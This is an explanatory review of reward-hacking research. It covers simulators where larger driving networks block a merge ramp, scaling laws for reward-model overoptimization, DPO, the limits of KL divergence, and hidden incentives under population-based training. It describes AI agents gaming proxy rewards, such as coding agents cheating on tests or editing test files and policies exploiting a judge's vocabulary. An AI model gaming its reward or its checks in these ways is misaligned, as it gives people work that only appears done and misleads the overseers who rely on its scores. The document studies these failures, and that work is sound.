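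The 19.3% figure is not an estimate of how often a human designer's reward will fail, because nobody designed these rewards. Pan and colleagues' five out of nine isn't one either, since they built their proxies to study misspecification. The useful finding is that the pattern occurs in ordinary small problems that nobody set up to produce it.

The geometry also doesn't predict which networks will reach the bad corner. Karwowski and colleagues computed their policies with an algorithm that knows the whole environment, so the policies didn't depend on exploration or network size. Their result explains why a nearly optimal agent would stop the car on the ramp, but not why a network of one size learns to do this when a smaller one doesn't.

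### Stopping before the fall

The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop training. The designers need an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. On the first stretch the proxy reward grows at its full rate per unit of distance travelled, and each turn slows it down. Training should stop once

rate of proxy gain < sin θ × full rate

Beyond this point, at least one possible true reward within the angle θ would start to fall.

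For the coding agent, θ is 66 degrees and sin θ is 0.91. The first stretch passes the test, but along the edge proxy reward grows at only a tenth of the full rate, so the rule stops training at the edge, where true reward peaks. Stopping there prevents the fall in true reward, but the agent still cheats 53% of the time and earns 0.38, where an honest agent would earn 0.8.

In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule prevented every drop in true reward, but it gave up an average of between 10% and 44% of that reward, depending on the environment. In the randomly generated problems, the mean loss was about 10% and the median was close to zero. On the cliff grids, the mean and median were both above 40%. The rule loses reward because it guards against every true reward within the angle, and most of them would have kept rising.

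For cases where there was a drop in true reward to prevent, the researchers fitted a line relating the size of the drop to the net reward lost by stopping early. The line crosses zero at a drop of about 0.21, where 1 is the full range of possible true reward. For smaller drops, stopping early lost more reward than it saved on average.

The rule also requires a reliable estimate of θ. If the real angle is larger than the estimate, the guarantee no longer holds. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of the true reward. In a traffic simulator with continuous speeds and positions, designers would also have to approximate the frequencies that define the polytope.

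### Whether the jump comes from the measurement

Sudden changes with scale have drawn suspicion since Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) questioned other researchers' reports of "emergent abilities" in language models, skills that are absent in small models and appear abruptly in large ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* argued that most of the abruptness came from how people scored the answers.

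Suppose a model is given a sum with a five-digit answer and earns credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p⁵. When p rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the score rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. Steady improvement on each digit therefore leaves the score near zero at first and then raises it quickly.

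A small test set makes this worse, because a success rate of 1% is hard to tell from zero. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic questions, they found that even the smallest GPT-3 models did better than chance. Testing only a few model sizes also makes gradual improvement look sudden. They had four GPT-3 models, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest.

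Schaeffer and colleagues also checked claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large set of language-model tests. More than 92% of the claimed cases used one of two scoring rules: an exact match with the target text, or a multiple-choice grade of 0 or 1. For LaMDA, a Google language model, the jumps in performance disappeared when they replaced the multiple-choice grade with a continuous score.

Pan and colleagues' results hold up well against the complaint about scoring, because commute time has no pass mark and a car stuck on a ramp behaves differently from a car that merges, however it is scored. The choice of horizontal axis can still exaggerate a drop. In the three-option example, under the exp(value / α) rule, true reward peaks at λ = 0.65. Two thirds of the fall from that peak happens in the last tenth of the λ scale, so the drop looks abrupt on a graph. When plotted against the idealized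 training steps from the earlier calculation, most of the same fall is spread between about step 2 and step 50 and looks gradual.

### One run at each size

The sampling problem is much more serious for phase transitions. Pan and colleagues don't report how many training runs they used for each point on their graphs. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) show why that number matters in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained hundreds of small transformers of different sizes to add numbers, changing only the random seed between models of the same size, and tested them on longer sums than they had seen in training. At many sizes, the models split into a group that could do the longer sums and a group that could not. The share that could grew gradually with model size, but anyone who trained only one model at each size could easily have seen a sudden jump.

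The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues switched to a continuous score, so the scoring rule had not created them. They found the same split in a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, after resetting its last layer 80 times and retraining it on a mix of news text and multiple-choice questions. When 10% of the mix was multiple-choice questions, some copies learned to answer in the required format and others kept scoring near zero. With more than 20%, all 80 copies learned the format.

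Suppose the ramp works the same way, and the chance that training produces a car that stops rises steadily over five network sizes, from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, with no threshold. With one run at each size, there is still a 57% chance that the graph shows a single clean switch, with all the smaller networks merging and all the larger ones stopping.

Zhao and colleagues found signs of a real minimum size. Single-layer models could not do the longer sums at any width. When the researchers added layers without changing the width, highly successful runs suddenly appeared at three layers, well below the depth at which most runs succeeded. There could also be a minimum size for stopping on the ramp, but it might be far below the size at which the graph drops.

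Of Pan and colleagues' four transitions, the ramp case is the clearest change in the kind of behaviour, since merging and stopping are plainly different. The COVID case is only partly a change in kind. The larger policy acts differently, but imposing restrictions sooner is a matter of degree, and a medium-sized policy might impose them somewhat sooner. Pan and colleagues report a sharp drop in reward for the other two, the proxies for lane changes and for speed near the merge, but they don't describe what the cars did, so it is unclear whether the behaviour changed in kind. None of the four establishes a particular network size at which hacking begins.

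The wider dispute has moved towards the view that the choice of metric explains some sudden jumps but not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced accuracy with continuous scores and still found a tipping point when it plotted performance against pre-training loss. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), also concludes that continuous scores smooth out some jumps and leave others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that averaging over easy and hard questions can create a false threshold, and recommends checking that a jump survives a change of metric, test subset and prompt. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it is still unclear which sudden changes in behaviour reflect a real change inside the model.

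### Later runs in the same simulators

Several groups have reused Pan and colleagues' simulators, mostly to test ways of preventing reward hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a reasonable proxy as one that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, such as ordinary human driving. Hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This is a stricter test than a fall in true reward from one network size to the next, because an agent could earn less than a smaller one and still do better than the base policy.

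They trained five agents per simulator, with these median true rewards:

| Simulator | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| COVID | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |

The autonomous cars blocked the ramp again. The standard deviation across the five traffic runs was only 3.53, and a single run with human-like driving would have raised it above 20, so all five must have gone badly wrong. This is good evidence that the hack is reliable in this setup, although five out of five is still compatible with a true rate as low as 55%.

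For the glucose row, Laidlaw and colleagues reversed the original test's two rewards, so that patient health is the true reward and the cost of treatment is the proxy. In their version, a small change in policy can have a large effect. An agent that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy each time stays close to it by the usual KL measure, which compares actions. But the shortfall accumulates, and the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. A graph of true reward against that kind of KL divergence could therefore show a steep fall even if the agent never adopted a new strategy. Laidlaw and colleagues got better results by penalizing changes in the situations the agent reaches rather than changes in its actions.

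These runs confirm the hacking but don't test the size threshold, because Laidlaw and colleagues varied the kind and strength of penalty rather than network size. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also uses one network size per simulator, with four layers of 512 units for traffic and two layers of 128 for COVID. To settle whether the threshold holds in the ramp task, someone would have to train many networks at each of many sizes and count how many stop the car.

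Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, tried to fix the proxy rewards themselves. Their method collects preferences between the trained agent's behaviour and that of a reference policy, then uses them to learn a correction to the reward. The experiments simulated these preferences from the true reward instead of collecting them from people. In the traffic and COVID simulators, further training on the corrected reward maintained or improved true reward. In the glucose simulator, true reward eventually declined again, so a correction that works at one level of optimization pressure can fail at a higher one.

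Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also noticed that some competing methods swung between good and bad policies as they collected more feedback, because small changes in the learned reward caused large changes in performance. This can happen because the best policy usually stays at one corner of the polytope while the reward direction turns, and then jumps to another. This jump isn't an artifact of measurement, but it comes from a change in the reward rather than from greater capability.

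Language models have since become the main test subjects, and their hacking is just as hard to tie to a fixed level of capability. *SimHack* (2026) notes that repeated runs of the same training recipe can start hacking at different steps. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), one model with 8 billion parameters never learned the exploit, even after training on examples of it. The models in *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) stopped hacking for a time, then resumed when honest solutions earned too little reward. *SpecBench* (2026) finds less reward hacking in stronger coding models than in weaker ones.

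## Overoptimization curves for language-model rewards

The simulator experiments compared a handful of network sizes, too few to show the shape of a decline in true reward. With language models, experimenters can vary optimization pressure in much finer steps. They can keep the best of 10 outputs, then the best of 11, or score the policy at any point in training, and plot true reward against optimization pressure. For one common kind of reward, a formula with two fitted numbers describes the curve quite well.

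That reward comes from a reward model, a language model trained to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's choices between pairs of responses, train a reward model on those choices, and train a policy to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model's score is the proxy reward, and people's actual preferences are the true reward.

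### A large model in place of people

Measuring true reward along a whole curve would take many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. They called its score the gold reward and treated it as the true reward.

They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred, and held back 10% of the pairs for testing. They trained proxy reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized a GPT-3-style policy against each proxy and used the gold model to measure the quality of its responses.

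They optimized the proxy reward in two ways. One was best-of-n selection, which draws n responses from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other was reinforcement learning with PPO, a standard algorithm, mostly with no KL penalty. The gold reward rose and then fell under both methods, while the proxy reward kept rising.

A real labeller may prefer a response that only looks right. The experiment leaves out this source of error because the gold model is correct by definition.

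### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. With the base policy's gold reward set to zero, the best fits were:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The numbers α and β are fitted separately for each method. A larger α means a faster rise, and a larger β means the proxy's errors cancel more of the gain.

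Gold reward peaks where the slope of its curve is zero. For best-of-n, α − 2βd = 0, so the peak is at d = α/2β, where the reward is α²/4β. A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs. For reinforcement learning, α − β ln d − β = 0, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the reward is βd.

Best-of-n falls back to the base policy's level at twice its peak distance, or four times the peak's KL divergence. Reinforcement learning still has 61% of its peak gain at twice its own peak distance, and has lost all of it by 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right close to the base policy, because it gives an infinite slope there.

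For best-of-n, the KL divergence has a simple formula:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 (invented values). The peak is then at d = 2, or 4 nats, which corresponds to about 147 responses.

| Responses drawn (n) | KL (nats) | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

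Most of the gain comes from the first 10 responses. Going from 147 to 60,000 responses takes 400 times as much computation and loses a third of the gain, and losing all of it would take about 24 million. Overoptimization by selection is slow because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of responses.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still fitted well. This test is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data they used to choose it.

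Random noise in the proxy could not produce the fall in gold reward by itself. If the gold reward and the proxy's error are independent and normally distributed, selecting for a higher proxy score also selects for a higher gold reward. Gold reward would rise more slowly than the proxy score (half as fast if the variances are equal) but would never fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well beyond the point where it helps.

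### Reward-model size, data and policy size

Larger proxies were less prone to overoptimization. β fell smoothly as proxies grew, roughly with the logarithm of their parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α worked well enough for every proxy size. This made it possible to predict the peak for a proxy of a given size.

More preference data also helped, but less predictably. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Random guessing gives a test loss of 0.693. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss only from 0.686 to 0.684, while training once on 8,000 lowered it to 0.655.

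The results on policy size are the most relevant to the claim that more capable agents hack their rewards sooner. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, optimized against the same proxy. The larger policy started with better responses and gained less from optimization, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. The larger policy didn't reach the peak in fewer training steps either, since its KL divergence was lower after the same number of steps. They repeated the comparison with a much larger proxy and got similar results.

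In this setting, a fivefold increase in policy size did not make overoptimization start sooner. This is weak evidence for a general rule, because the comparison covers only two sizes, both small by current standards. It does show that the pattern from the traffic simulator, where only the larger networks blocked the ramp, doesn't necessarily apply elsewhere. One possible reason is that a small driving network may be unable to represent the exploit, whereas even a small language model can write a long or flattering answer.

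### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Developers can also skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. The best-known method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred responses more likely, relative to the base policy, than rejected ones. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarizing Reddit posts. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven strengths of KL constraint. They used a win rate in place of a gold reward, measuring how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

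Under all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. With looser constraints, most runs of the largest model did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse.

The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these curves with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted them about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula did. The data therefore support a curve that rises and then falls, but are little evidence for one formula over the other.

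Policy size did affect overoptimization here, but in the opposite direction from the simulators. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its base policy under the same constraint and began to overoptimize almost immediately. The largest model overoptimized less, and under IPO it showed little or no overoptimization. However, these methods treat the policy's own probabilities as an implicit reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model. Gao and colleagues had already found that larger reward models are more robust, which could explain the whole effect.

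DPO can overoptimize even though it has no reward model to exploit. Rafailov and colleagues explain this with a case of three possible responses, A, B and C, and two contradictory comparisons, one ranking A above B and the other ranking B above A. The DPO loss is lowest when the policy treats A and B equally, whether it splits its probability evenly between them or always gives C, which nobody has judged. Real preference data cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, so training can shift probability onto unjudged ones without increasing the loss.

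### How much reward a preference dataset can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as:

√min(ln M, K)

The smaller of ln M and K limits the gain. If K is smaller, the policy could still use more of the information in the proxy. Once K exceeds ln M, the data provide no more useful information, so moving further from the base policy is pointless or harmful.

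The proof uses a simplified world with a large stock of possible responses. Each has a gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a random fraction p of the stock relevant. The base policy picks among relevant responses without knowing their rewards. No policy can then gain more than:

σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

K limits the gain because shifting probability towards better responses increases K. A standard inequality bounds the gain by K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t, and choosing t to minimise this bound gives σ√(2K).

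M limits how well the policy can do because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The best guess about a response that appears in no comparison is that it is average, so the policy can do no better than choose the best of those 2pM responses. The expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most about σ√(2 ln(2pM)).

To show that a policy can get close to this ceiling, Aouad and colleagues compare every pair among about √(2M) responses. This uses all M comparisons and gives a complete ranking, and the policy picks the best relevant response. The gain is about σ√(2 ln(p√(2M))) when K is large enough. Because of the inner square root, the logarithm is only about half as large as in the ceiling, so the two bounds differ by a factor of about √2. If the labels are noisy, ranking responses by the share of comparisons they win gives the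 same growth.

More data therefore helps very little. If every response is relevant, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the ceiling from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget of about ln(pM), but in practice the theory leaves a wide range of possible budgets. With M = 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the recommended budget is 12.6 nats, equivalent to best-of-n with about 815,000 responses. In the all-pairs construction, the comparisons stop providing information at about 6.7 nats, or 2,100 responses. The right value of p for real prompts is also unknown.

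Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold reward in their experiments. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with 300 comparisons for each prompt. They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-n, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n. They also reweighted the responses by the exponential of their proxy score, which approximates the KL-penalized optimum.

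A straight line in √ln M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward across the three proxy sizes and both methods. When random noise flipped a third of the labels, the figure was about 95% to 96%. For the smallest proxy without noise, the alternatives compare as follows:

| Peak gold reward as a linear function of | R² |
|---|---|
| √ln M | 99.2% |
| ln M | 99.0% |
| √M | 80.3% |
| M | 57.1% |

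The experiments clearly rule out growth proportional to M or √M, but √ln M and ln M are much harder to tell apart over this range. For the smallest proxy, the results don't distinguish them, and ln M fits slightly better when the labels are noisy. For the two larger proxies without noise, √ln M predicts significantly better.

All of these figures concern M, with n set to its best value for each proxy. They don't test the part of the law in which K is the limit. Aouad and colleagues trained no policies, and name policy training and human preferences as the next things to test.

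In the theory, optimizing the proxy harder can raise expected gold reward only up to a limit but never lowers it, because the proxy is the best possible estimate of gold reward from the data. The drops that Gao and colleagues observed must come from the ways trained reward models are worse than that ideal.

### Average reward and particular exploits

These laws describe average gold reward, for one proxy and one method of optimization. Gold scores on a single prompt can follow a quite different pattern. Gao and colleagues list the responses that best-of-n selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples it selected "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 it selected a rambling sentence about a tornado, which scored −0.34, and with 30,000 a definition of a pothole, which scored 0.55. By then the proxy score had risen to 0.95, from −0.19 for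 a single sample. The smooth curve appears only after averaging over many prompts, so it doesn't rule out sudden changes on individual prompts, or the kind of phase transition reported in the simulators.

Even the average need not be hump-shaped. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) says that under best-of-n, average true reward can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The paper offers a proof that the average never turns more than once for any bounded true reward, but that is too general. Suppose that true reward is 1 for outputs between the 60th and 80th percentiles of proxy score and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. The average is then 0.20 at n = 1, 0.30 at n = 3, 0.03 at n = 30 and 0.63 at n = 1,000, so it turns twice. The claim needs the further assumption that true reward doesn't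 itself go up and down repeatedly as the proxy score rises.

The curves also don't show what a policy exploited. A loss of 0.3 in average gold reward could mean that a policy writes every answer at twice the useful length, or gives disastrous answers to a few prompts. Rafailov and colleagues examined length as one possible exploit and found that smaller models relied on it more. When they corrected for length in training, overoptimization continued and may even have got worse, so the policies also exploited something other than length.

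A curve also cannot show whether an agent will control a particular variable in a causal influence diagram. A reward model scores a response to a prompt, so the diagram is D → Y → U, where Y is the text of the response. The only possible instrumental control incentive is on that text, because there is no test file or off switch between the response and the score. The policies exploited mistakes in how a fixed model judges text, but they did not change the process that produces the reward. An agent that could edit its tests might also produce a smooth curve of average reward, but α and β would not reveal whether it had edited them. Researchers would have to check what the agent did, as they do in the coding experiments on hacking onset.

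Gao and colleagues also warn that the trends could break down, perhaps abruptly, in models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy. They assumed that their own policies were too weak to do this.

### Where KL divergence misleads

All of these curves use KL divergence to measure optimization pressure, though it is often a poor measure. The best-of-n formula gives only an upper limit on the divergence. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the formula is accurate when every output is very unlikely and n is not too large, as with long responses that each get a different score. It can be far too high when many outputs get the same score.

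The coding agent from the worked calculation is such a case, because its reward is always 0 or 1. Honest work passes 80% of the time and cheating 90%, but the base policy cheats only once in 1,000 attempts, so about 80% of its attempts pass. Selecting a passing attempt can never move the policy by more than ln(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats. The formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. Someone who relied on it would conclude that the agent had resisted strong pressure to cheat, but selection had barely changed the policy, and the share of cheating had risen only from 0.10% to 0.11%.

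KL divergence is also a bad basis for comparing methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed much more of it than best-of-n, both to improve gold reward and to overoptimize. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, measured how much is wasted. They prove that the best possible gain under a KL penalty is:

gain = penalty weight × [KL(π ‖ π₀) + KL(π₀ ‖ π)]

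At a penalty weight of 0.0145, the coding agent cheats half the time, and the two divergences are 2.76 and 0.69. The formula then gives a gain of 0.05, which matches the rise in average reward from 0.80 to 0.85. On summarization and safety tasks, best-of-n came close to the best possible reward at every KL divergence tested, while PPO and GRPO achieved only a fraction of it.

Reward grows with the square root of KL divergence when rewards are normally distributed, but not necessarily for other distributions. Monteiro Paes and colleagues present their formula as a refutation of the square-root relationship, but for normally distributed rewards it reduces to σ√(2K), the same limit that Aouad and colleagues derive.

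Models can also differ in how much they overoptimize at similar KL divergences. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for varied outputs. Pythia models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters drifted steadily from their base policies without collapsing at first, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model severely overoptimized at similar KL values. A single KL limit would not have suited all three models, and overoptimization did not consistently increase or decrease with model size.

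Rare responses with very large proxy rewards cause a different problem. Suppose the base policy gives some response once in a million attempts, and the trained policy gives it once in a thousand. This change adds only about 0.006 nats of KL divergence. If the proxy mistakenly scores that response at 10,000, the average proxy reward rises by about 10, while true quality barely changes. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not very rare, a policy can reach any average proxy reward, however high, with arbitrarily small KL divergence.

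They did not find this in practice. The reward models they tested appeared to be light-tailed. The best response from a search for high scores was very unlikely under the base policy. Using it 1% of the time would have increased the divergence from the base policy by over 13 nats and raised the average reward by about 0.02. A test suite that returns 0 or 1 is safe from this particular problem because its reward is bounded.

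Optimization is even harder to measure when developers rewrite a system's prompt, because a one-line edit can change behaviour a great deal. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes an edit that led a defect-finding system to adopt vocabulary that its judge scored highly. The judge's pass rate for the system's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in finding defects did not change. Wahi argues that distance from the base policy cannot be used to rank systems by vulnerability, because a small change may be enough to reach an exploit.

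### Alternatives to KL divergence

The proxy reward is the simplest alternative measure of pressure. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward.

Other work also constrains a distance but measures it differently. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend the chi-squared divergence between the states and actions that two policies reach, and prove that a penalty based on it guarantees a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. This divergence is much more sensitive than KL divergence to behaviour that is rare in the base policy. If a policy always edits the test file, lowering the base policy's rate of doing so from 1% to one in a million only triples the KL divergence, but for a single decision it raises the chi-squared divergence from 99 to 999,999.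 *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) applies the constraint inside the reward model's own compressed representation of responses, which lets the policy change its wording more freely than a token-by-token KL penalty does.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) removes the KL penalty and instead trains the reward model to give cautious scores to unfamiliar responses. Policies trained on this reward model could move far from the base policy without hacking the reward. With the ordinary proxy, removing the penalty made performance much worse. A large KL divergence is therefore dangerous only if the reward model is wrong about the responses the policy moves toward.

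Khalaf and colleagues look for the point where the true score peaks, which they call the hacking threshold. Their algorithm sets the number of responses for best-of-n using a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores. It doesn't assume a particular formula for the curve, but someone has to supply the true scores.

Despite these options, a KL penalty is still the most popular way to control optimization in RLHF as of 2026, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

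The method closest to a forecast comes from Monteiro Paes and colleagues, who use only the base policy's outputs to estimate, before any training, the best reward achievable at each KL divergence from that policy. They used 10,000 outputs per prompt and found that 1,000 were usually enough. These sample sizes work for ordinary improvements in quality, but not for a rare exploit. If the base policy edits its tests once in a million attempts, there is a 1% chance that 10,000 outputs contain an example, so the estimate would almost certainly leave out a behaviour that training might eventually make dominant.

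## Incentives that a learning algorithm hides or reveals

A reward model scores each response as soon as the policy writes it, so the learning algorithm immediately registers any gain from exploiting the model's mistakes. Other behaviours increase reward only later, or through events the algorithm doesn't credit to the agent, so training can continue indefinitely without producing them. Switching algorithms can produce them quickly, even if the task and the reward stay the same.

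### Bad predictions that make later ones easier

Krueger and colleagues demonstrated this with two tests small enough to work through by hand. In one, a learner predicts two random numbers at every step, both with a mean of 0. The second number always has a variance of 1. The variance of the first depends on what the learner predicted for the second number one step earlier. If that prediction was above 0.5, the variance is zero, so the first number is trivial to predict. Otherwise the variance is σ².

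The loss is squared error, and the intended answer is 0 for both numbers. Predicting just over 0.5 for the second number raises the expected loss by about 0.25 now and lowers it by σ² on the next step. If σ² is greater than 0.25, a learner that always did this would have a lower average loss than one that always gave the intended answer.

Gradient descent doesn't find this strategy. It adjusts each prediction according to the slope of the current loss, which has no term for the next step. For the second number, following the slope always moves the average prediction back towards 0, so longer training only makes the learner better at the intended task.

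Performative prediction, the study of models that change the data they later face, has names for the two solutions. A model is performatively stable if it is the best predictor of the data it produces. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower loss when each is measured on the data it produces. In the prediction test, the intended answer is stable, while predicting just over 0.5 is optimal whenever σ² is greater than 0.25. Repeated retraining leads to the stable solution because the second number averages 0 whatever the learner predicts. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) extend both concepts to data that also drift for outside reasons, and analyse when repeated retraining can keep up with the drift.

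### A prisoner's dilemma against a past self

In the other test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its own previous action serves as the other player's move. Its rewards are:

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns 0.5 more than cooperating on the current step, whatever the agent did on the previous step, but cooperating raises the next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5.

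Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so the algorithm counts only the present reward. They wanted the agent to defect, because an agent that optimizes only the present reward has no incentive to change its future circumstances. A diagram of the whole environment still has a path from each action through the next state to the next reward, so it admits an instrumental control incentive on that state.

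Cooperating has a long-run payoff gap of +0.5, but the algorithm's updates are based on a gap of −0.5. The rule from the worked calculation implies that the log-odds of cooperating fall by 0.5 at every step, so more training makes cooperation rarer. Agents trained with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, did learn to defect.

### Adding population-based training

The outer loop in these experiments is population-based training, a method for tuning settings such as the learning rate. After each interval of a fixed number of steps, it replaces the worst 20% of the learners with copies of the best 20%, including their parameters, and randomly changes every learner's settings. Krueger and colleagues added population-based training to both tests without changing the loss, the rewards or the discount factor. They ranked the learners by their results on the last step of each interval.

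Learners in large populations often predicted more than 0.5 in the prediction test and cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. The experiments used populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners, and the effect was stronger with larger populations and shorter intervals.

This happens because, under the payoff table, a learner that cooperates with a fixed probability p has an average reward of (p − 1)/2. That reward rises with p, so selection favours cooperation, while the gradient updates within each interval favour defection. A short interval leaves fewer gradient updates between rounds of selection, and a large population is more likely to include an unusually cooperative learner worth copying.

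Part of the effect arises because selection has a longer horizon. If the interval is longer than one step, a learner's last reward depends on what it did earlier in the interval. To isolate this, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximize total reward over the interval. Cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step.

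Population-based training produced cooperation even with one-step intervals, so a longer horizon can't explain the cooperation. The likely cause is a correlation between past and present actions. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so cooperators tend to collect the rewards that follow cooperation.

Suppose five learners all cooperate, earning 0 each, and one switches to defecting. It earns 0.5, so selection copies it over one of the others. On the next step, the new defector earns 0.5 and the original earns −0.5. Krueger and colleagues write that this cycle repeats. But by their payoff table, both defectors earn −0.5 on the third step, while the cooperators still earn 0. Selection then replaces the defectors one at a time, and after the fifth step all five learners cooperate again.

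### Q-learning runs that kept cooperating

To test the correlation by itself, Krueger and colleagues used Q-learning with no outer loop. Q-learning estimates the value of each action, and with a discount factor of zero, that estimate is the average reward the action has earned. If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But an agent that usually repeats its previous action mostly gets −0.5 when it defects and 0 when it cooperates, which makes cooperating look better.

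The agents chose at random on 10% of steps and otherwise chose the action with the higher estimate. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating on about 80–90% of steps.

A rough calculation shows how this can last. While the agent prefers to cooperate, it defects on about 5% of steps, nearly always after cooperating, and these defections earn 0.45 on average. The estimate for defecting therefore climbs until it passes the one for cooperating. The agent then defects nearly every time, which earns −0.45 on average, so the estimate for defecting falls again. If we ignore the steps on which the agent switches, the two estimates balance when it cooperates about 89% of the time.

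In a set of 30 runs that included the original five, only 10 agents mostly cooperated, so three out of five overstates how common this is. Even that required starting the agents with a made-up memory of earning −0.5 for defecting and a first state in which they had just cooperated. Without this kind of start, they always learned to defect. The cooperation did persist in runs of 50,000 steps, so the agents weren't just slow to learn to defect. But we can learn little from these runs about how often a discount factor of zero fails to make an agent short-sighted in practice.

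### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, places each learner in a separate copy of the environment and moves it to a different copy after every step. If a learner cooperates, the benefit goes to the next learner to occupy that copy. Cooperation then raises a rival's score, so selection no longer favours it.

In both tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of 10 with one-step intervals, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also kept every Q-learning agent from cooperating most of the time.

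### The recommender and its 60% threshold

The last experiment simulated a news service with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Showing users an article raises their interest in its topic, and users who like what they see come back more often. A small network learned to predict which article each user would click. The audience changes under any algorithm in this simulation, so the experiment tested whether population-based training would make it change more.

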